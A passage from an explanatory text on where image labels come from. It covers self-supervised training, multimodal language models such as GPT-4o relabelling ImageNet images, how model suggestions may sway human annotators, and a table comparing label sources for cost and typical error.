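Training without labels also loses some useful information. For images that a viewer can identify only by reading the text in them, Volkov and colleagues measured scores of 90.1% for DINOv3 with nearest neighbours and 96.1% for the largest SigLIP 2. Captions often repeat words that appear in a picture, so training on them encourages a model to learn to read much more than matching two crops of the same photograph does.

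Self-supervised training is attractive because unlabelled images are cheap and plentiful, and a few labels are enough to name the groups. The computing is expensive, but one trained network can serve many tasks. A hospital with 100,000 scans and 500 biopsies could train a network on all the scans, then use the biopsies to name the groups and test the network.

### A language model as annotator

Multimodal language models can label images from written instructions at a small cost per image. Kisel and colleagues started with 2,972 images on which their new labels contradicted the original ImageNet label. GPT-4o gave a usable answer that differed from the new labels on about half of these, roughly 1,520 images, and annotators reviewed the disagreements.

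The annotators also saw answers from SigLIP 2, and no answer carried a name. The published percentages imply the following division:

| Annotators' decision | Images with one class in the new labels | Images with several classes |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the new label with GPT-4o's answer | 34.1% | 5.7% |
| Combined GPT-4o's answer with the new label | 18.5% | 43.8% |
| Kept at least part of the new label and added nothing from GPT-4o | 30.9% | 47.5% |
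| Chose something else | 16.5% | 3.0% |

The first two rows make up the half in which people adopted or added the model's answer. Volkov and colleagues say that in the other half, the annotators had been right and the model wrong. This is nearly true for images with several classes. For images with one class, it is true of only about two-thirds of that half. In the remaining third, the annotators rejected both GPT-4o's answer and their own team's earlier label. Overall, careful annotators had been entirely wrong on half of the disputed single-class images.

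To save money, Kisel and colleagues had GPT-4o answer with class numbers instead of names, which lowered its accuracy by four points in a separate test.

Over the whole validation set, a language model alone would still be a poor replacement for the original labels. Those are valid for 91% of the images that show an ImageNet class, while GPT-5.4 gives a valid answer for 78%. This is compatible with Volkov and colleagues' conclusion that a language model outperforms crowd workers without training or expertise, because ImageNet's workers only had to accept or reject names from the search engine. Many of those names probably came from people who knew what the photograph showed.

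Language models also make systematic errors. In the weasel family, GPT-4o recognised all 26 weasels, all 65 domestic ferrets and 38 of the 40 minks, but only 5 of the 28 polecats. SigLIP 2 recognised 22 of the same polecats. Asking GPT-4o again would not help, just as more crowd workers would not help with sidewinders.

How images are grouped can also change a model's answers. Kisel and colleagues sent images to GPT-4o in groups of ten. Its agreement with the original labels was 75.8% for mixed groups and 86.0% when all ten images had the same original label, because it tended to give a whole group one answer. Qwen3-VL's agreement was 63.5% for mixed groups and 77.0% for same-label groups. Checking a dataset one class folder at a time could therefore give far too favourable a result.

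A model's answer outside the permitted list can indicate that the image shows none of the listed classes. GPT-4o gave such answers for 5.3% of all images, but for 16.4% of those that show no ImageNet class. If a model answers "seagull" when the list has no gulls, the image may need a new class or may need to be removed from the set.

### People and models together

Volkov and colleagues combine trained annotators with models because the two have complementary strengths. For example, a model's suggestion can remind an annotator of a class they had forgotten. A second round of checks on ReImageNet is still under way. In this round, annotators see answers from multimodal language models, with a box around each proposed object and the written definition of its class. For similar species, the team recommends relying on expert-checked collections such as iNaturalist.

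Researchers can also use models to choose which labels people should review. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, flag a label when two models each predict a different label with high confidence. They first adjust each model's confidence so that, for example, answers with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. They report that this finds mislabelled ImageNet images more accurately than earlier methods.

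A second model is more useful for finding wrong labels when its mistakes differ from the first model's. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images have wrong labels, and two models, each wrong on 10% of the images, flag a label when both disagree with it. Suppose they flag 90 of the wrong labels. If their mistakes are independent, they also flag about 9 of the 900 correct labels, so 91% of the flagged labels are wrong. If their mistakes are identical, they flag 90 correct labels, and only half of the flagged labels are wrong. In both cases, they miss any wrong label that they also predict.

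Guo found many such misses in ImageNet-A. Two vision-language models serving as judges found wrong labels on 4.0% of the images, while the volunteer found them on 10%. This difference is a reason not to treat agreement between models as proof that a label is correct.

### Suggestions that sway annotators

Showing people a model's answer can also lead them to accept it when they should not. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own work. Hiding the models' names prevents annotators from trusting a model because it is famous, but they still see the suggested class.

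The existing evidence is not enough to determine how large the effect is. In the GPT-4o study, the model's accuracy on the images with one class rose from 34% to 55% after the second look. Some of that rise must reflect real corrections, but some could come from the suggestions themselves. Kisel and colleagues describe no comparison group that looked again without suggestions. ReImageNet records several classes for 33% of images, compared with 11% to 22% in four earlier relabelling projects. Volkov and colleagues attribute the higher share to their early rule of labelling every visible object, but a screen with 20 suggested classes may also have contributed.

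Even a modest tendency for annotators to accept a model's answers can change how models rank. Suppose model A is right on 800 of 1,000 test images and model B on 820. Annotators label 900 images correctly without help but accept A's answer on the 100 hardest.

| | Right on 900 easier images | Right on 100 hardest | True accuracy | Matches with the labels on the hardest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
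| Model A | 760 | 40 | 80% | 100 | 86% |
| Model B | 770 | 50 | 82% | 35 | 80.5% |

Model A now appears 5.5 points better, although it is 2 points worse. Volkov and colleagues similarly warn that test sets labelled entirely by models may measure agreement with the labelling model instead of ability. They add that some of the language models they used are closed products, so other researchers may be unable to reproduce the models' answers later.

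A team could measure how much suggestions influence annotators by showing them to a random half of the annotators and including some that it knows to be wrong. The effect is the difference in how often the two halves choose those wrong classes. For a test set, a cautious team would have people answer before showing them the models' answers, and would use suggestions from a model that it does not plan to test.

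### Choosing a source

The sources differ in what they cost, how they fail and whether they can supply information that people cannot see in the image.

| Source | Main cost | Typical error | Can it go beyond human sight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded facts and laboratory tests | From a simple question to a blood sample | Missing values, or a record of something related to the intended label | Yes, if the image contains a trace of the fact |
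| Biopsy | An invasive procedure and a pathologist's time | Covers only patients who looked suspicious | Yes, for those patients |
| Later outcomes | Years of follow-up, and many patients for each rare event | Depends on treatment and on who stays in the records | Yes |
| Patients' reports | A questionnaire | Differences in how people feel and report pain | Yes, but the label is subjective |
| Web captions | Little per image, but a huge collection and much computing | Vague or incomplete text, and common misnamings | Yes, where the writer knew more than the picture shows |
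| No labels | Computing, and some labels to name the groups | Takes on the errors of whatever names the groups | It can separate groups that people confuse, but cannot name them |
| Multimodal language models | A small fee per image, plus human checks | Systematic errors that repeated questions do not remove | Possibly, but only another source can confirm it |

A project can use several of these sources at once. The most reliable labels usually belong in the test set, even if there are only a few hundred, because mistakes there distort every later comparison. A hospital could train on thousands of radiologists' readings and test on patients with complete follow-up. The test set should include patients who were not sent for a biopsy, because otherwise it would leave out the cancers that radiologists missed.
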